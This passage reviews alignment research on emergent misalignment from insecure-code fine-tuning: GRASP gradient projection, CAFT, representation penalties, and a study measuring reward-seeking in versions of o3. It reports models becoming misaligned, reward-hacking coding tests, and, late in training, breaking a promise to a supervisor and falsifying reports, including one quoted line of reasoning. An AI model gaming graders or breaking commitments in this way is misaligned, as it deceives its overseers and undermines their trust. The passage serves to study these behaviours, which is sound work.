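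CAFT depends on someone recognising the unwanted concept. Gilligan-Lee, Egan and colleagues (2026), in *Unsupervised Identification and Removal of Spurious Correlations During Fine-Tuning*, propose finding it without labels. They reason that insecure code contains many flaws, such as a password stored in the program or a database open to injected commands, but that the same malicious persona accompanies all of them. Training should therefore push the weights towards the persona in the same direction on every example, but towards particular flaws in many directions.

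Their method, GRASP, uses LoRA, a common form of fine-tuning that leaves the original weights alone and learns a correction to each of many weight matrices. It has three stages:

1. Fine-tune the model normally and keep the correction to each matrix.
2. Find the strongest single component of each correction, given by its top pair of singular vectors. This pair consists of an input direction *v*, which the matrix reads, and an output direction *u*, which it writes.
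3. Discard the corrections and start again. At every step, take the gradient *G*, which shows how the error changes with each weight, and replace it with

*G* − (*u*<sup>T</sup>*Gv*) *uv*<sup>T</sup>.

If *u* and *v* are both (1, 0) and *G* has the rows (3, 1) and (2, 4), the new gradient has the rows (0, 1) and (2, 4). The model can still learn everything except a stronger link from *v* to *u*.

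Gilligan-Lee and colleagues prove that the strongest component matches the trait if each gradient is the sum of a trait part and a task part, and three assumptions hold:

- *The trait is coherent.* Every example pushes the weights in the same trait direction, although the strength may vary.
- *The task is complex.* Its average push spreads about evenly over many directions.
- *The pairing is surprising.* The original model did not expect this trait to accompany this task, so the trait's push is much stronger than the task's.

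Let *R* be the strength of the trait's average push divided by that of the task's, and let *r* be the number of directions over which the task spreads. Multiply the cosine similarity between the true and estimated *u* by the same similarity for *v*, ignoring signs. With plenty of data, the result is at least about

1 − 2/(*R*√*r*).

If the trait's push is ten times as strong as the task's and the task spreads over 16 directions, the bound is 0.95. If the trait's push is half as strong as the task's, the bound is 0, which every pair of directions meets, so it guarantees nothing.

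Gilligan-Lee and colleagues consider this appropriate, because there is then no dominant unwanted trait to identify. But every nonzero correction has a strongest component, and GRASP will subtract it whether or not the guarantee holds. For example, the fact and cue in the first section's two-weight network always agree in training, so training changes both weights equally, and the only component of the change is the direction (1, 1). Subtracting it would stop the network from learning anything.

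As a check, they recommend looking for a large gap between the strongest component and the next, and judging whether the strongest one represents something unwanted. A person has to make that judgment because the gap shows only that one component dominates.

### Results on code, medicine and politics

The table shows results for a 32-billion-parameter coding model fine-tuned on insecure code. The researchers asked eight general questions 100 times each and excluded incoherent answers. The task score is the share of flawed code on held-out coding requests. Higher is better because the task was to write flawed code. An epoch is one pass through the training data.

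| Method | Misaligned answers | Task score |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning, about 2 epochs | 4.0% | 93.9% |
| CAFT, principal components | 0.5% | 84.8% |
| CAFT, SAE features | 2.4% | 87.3% |
| Gradient subtraction with a labelled direction, 1 epoch | 0.6% | 78.8% |
| The same, 2 epochs | 3.3% | 93.6% |
| GRASP, 2 epochs | 0.0% | 86.2% |
| GRASP, 3 epochs | 0.0% | 92.3% |

GRASP did best overall, and removing its component preserved most of the task performance, which is good evidence that the component represented the persona. Gilligan-Lee and colleagues say that GRASP kept 98% of the task performance, but they compare three epochs of GRASP with about two of ordinary training. After two epochs, GRASP had kept 92%. The CAFT figures appear to come from the original paper, so differences in training may explain part of CAFT's disadvantage.

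The general questions also lacked the kind of cue that made the educational models misbehave, so the zero result doesn't rule out misalignment on prompts that resemble the training data.

The other two experiments used a model with 1.5 billion parameters. One trained it on 7,049 conversations containing subtly wrong medical advice. The other trained it on 3,407 Reddit documents about finance, 70% of them right-leaning, and measured whether its answers on subjects such as immigration also moved to the right. Both compared GRASP with two other methods, which delete the direction GRASP found from the model's activations either only during fine-tuning, as in CAFT, or only when running the fine-tuned model.

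| | Misaligned answers | Medical task (0–5) | Right-leaning answers | Financial content (0–5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | – | – | 33.6% | 1.69 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 2.7% | 2.28 | 47.3% | 0.77 |
| Deletion during training | 1.3% | 2.85 | 45.9% | 0.87 |
| Deletion when running | 0.3% | 1.18 | 41.6% | 0.82 |
| GRASP | 0.5% | 2.28 | 39.7% | 0.99 |

The medical score measures how closely answers to medical questions followed the misleading style of the training data. GRASP reduced misalignment elsewhere about fivefold without changing this score.

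In the political experiment, GRASP removed more than half of the shift to the right, and the model gave more substantial financial answers than it did after ordinary fine-tuning. However, every form of fine-tuning made those answers worse than before. A method that learned less from the Reddit data would also have reduced the political shift and scored higher on the financial answers than ordinary fine-tuning. The experiment included no shorter or weaker training run to test this.

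Such a comparison would have been useful because stopping training early can work well. In the seven training runs on insecure code where Schreiber and Goldstein found emergent misalignment, the model had learned an average of 93% of the coding task by the last checkpoint before the misalignment appeared.

### Removing the correlation and keeping the concept

Gilligan-Lee and colleagues argue that fine-tuning should not delete a concept just because the data pair it with a task. The original model may use the concept legitimately, and only the new dependence on it is unwanted. The two-weight network illustrates how this approach differs from CAFT.

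Suppose the original weights are 0 on the fact and 0.4 on the cue, and fine-tuning has to raise the score to 1 when both are present. Suppose also that CAFT and GRASP are both given the correct direction for the cue.

| Method | Final weights | Fact and cue present | Fact present, cue absent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | (0.3, 0.7) | 1 | −0.4 |
| CAFT | (1, 0.4) | 1.4 | 0.6 |
| GRASP | (0.6, 0.4) | 1 | 0.2 |

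CAFT removes the cue during training, so training sets the fact's weight to produce the whole score. When the cue returns, it adds its old contribution and the score is too high. GRASP keeps the cue in place during training, so the fact's weight supplies only the part of the score that the cue does not.

But CAFT also leaves the original weight of 0.4 untouched, so the objection that removal destroys a useful concept applies mainly to methods that delete the concept when the model runs. In the medical experiment, deleting the direction at that stage lowered the task score to 1.18 and produced 65 refusals in 800 answers, perhaps because the direction also carried correlated properties, as with grammatical number in BERT. Deleting it during training gave a better medical score than GRASP. The results support keeping the concept available in the finished model, but they are mixed on whether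 it must also be available during training.

Keeping the concept has a drawback too. If the original model's dependence on it was already unwanted, GRASP preserves that dependence.

Fel, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations*, give another reason to keep a concept: a model has to recognise harm to refuse a harmful request. They trained an image model on 2,066 pictures in which all waterbirds appeared over water and all landbirds over land. They found a direction for the background using counterfactual input pairs, which showed each of 64 birds on both backgrounds. They then penalised the model whenever its answer depended on that direction.

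Accuracy on the worst of the four bird-and-background combinations rose from 51.6% to between 93% and 97.7%. Some versions of the penalty left the background fully readable by the original probe. But the most accurate versions largely erased the background, so keeping the concept did not improve accuracy here.

Their experiments also show how an unwanted concept can return. When they kept the penalised direction fixed, the model began to encode the background in another direction. Recalculating the direction every 100 steps largely prevented this. *BLOCK-EM* (Ustaomeroglu and Qu, 2026) penalised increases in selected SAE features and reduced emergent misalignment by 93%, but the misalignment could return with prolonged training. The labelled direction in the coding experiment failed in a similar way in its second epoch. GRASP's directions are also fixed. Its misalignment stayed at zero through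 three epochs but might return with longer training.

### Separating two motives by teaching conflicting beliefs

Training can also leave a model's motive undetermined. Reinforcement learning rewards a model for outputs that an automated *grader*, such as a reward model, scores highly. As long as the grader rewards what the developers intend, a model that follows their intentions behaves the same as one that does whatever it believes will score well. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) calls the second tendency *reward-seeking* and measures it in versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different stages of a training run without safety training.

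They made two copies of each version and fine-tuned them on thousands of invented articles, memos and other documents. For one copy, the documents said the grader preferred one way of writing a list in code and users preferred another. For the other copy, they swapped the preferences. The documents described these preferences but never showed a model acting on them. Any difference in how the two copies then write code shows whose preference has more influence.

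Teaching a model only what the grader prefers would not have worked, because the model might infer that users want the same thing. In early tests by Højmark and colleagues, a model trained to please OpenAI's leadership adopted a coding style after learning that EU law required it, because it assumed the leadership would agree.

To check the method, Højmark and colleagues trained three versions of gpt-oss-120b, an open OpenAI model: one to please the grader, one to please users and one to please the leadership. The method usually identified the party each version was trained to please. It failed for the user-pleasing version on three of four sets of tasks, where the grader appeared to have slightly more influence than users. They attribute this to weak training of that version, which had started from a model that already favoured the grader.

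Averaged over 14 sets of coding tasks, the grader's advantage over users, the leadership and EU law grew during o3's training. The differences among those three changed comparatively little. This makes it less likely that later versions were simply better at learning from the documents, because better learning should have widened those differences too.

The researchers then used documents in which the grader wanted tasks completed by any means and the leadership wanted honesty, or documents in which these preferences were swapped. In the test, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, but could finish the task only by using it.

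| Version of o3 | Broke the promise: grader wants completion, leadership wants honesty | Broke the promise: grader wants honesty, leadership wants completion |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

A second test, in which the model could falsify reports, also showed a small difference early in training and a large one late.

This design changes both beliefs at once. Like the compliance test for lie detectors, it therefore shows only which influence was stronger, and the leadership's wishes may still have had some effect.

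The method also gave the expected result on models whose training had rewarded them for cheating on coding tests. In gpt-oss-120b, this training raised the average difference in favour of the grader on one coding style from 33 to 86 percentage points. In Kimi K2.5, the difference rose from 2 to 15 points. The documents never mentioned the cheating methods, so the models had apparently learned something broader than those methods.

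It is still unclear whether beliefs taught this way act like those a model acquires in ordinary training. Earlier work found that they transfer to related tasks, persist when challenged and resemble real knowledge internally, but the models often failed to recall them during more complex tasks. In the early version of o3, both sets of documents also reduced promise-breaking well below its original rate, probably because they drew attention to honesty in general. The documents therefore changed more than the model's beliefs about the grader.

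One transcript from the late version shows how hard it is to separate the two kinds of belief. The model recalled a "doc snippet" saying that the leadership treated broken commitments as failures, decided that this test could not be the one described, and broke its promise because graders usually check whether the code passes its tests. It may have based that decision on what it already believed about graders. Højmark and colleagues did not broadly compare the models on unrelated tasks before and after the extra training, so they may have missed other side effects.
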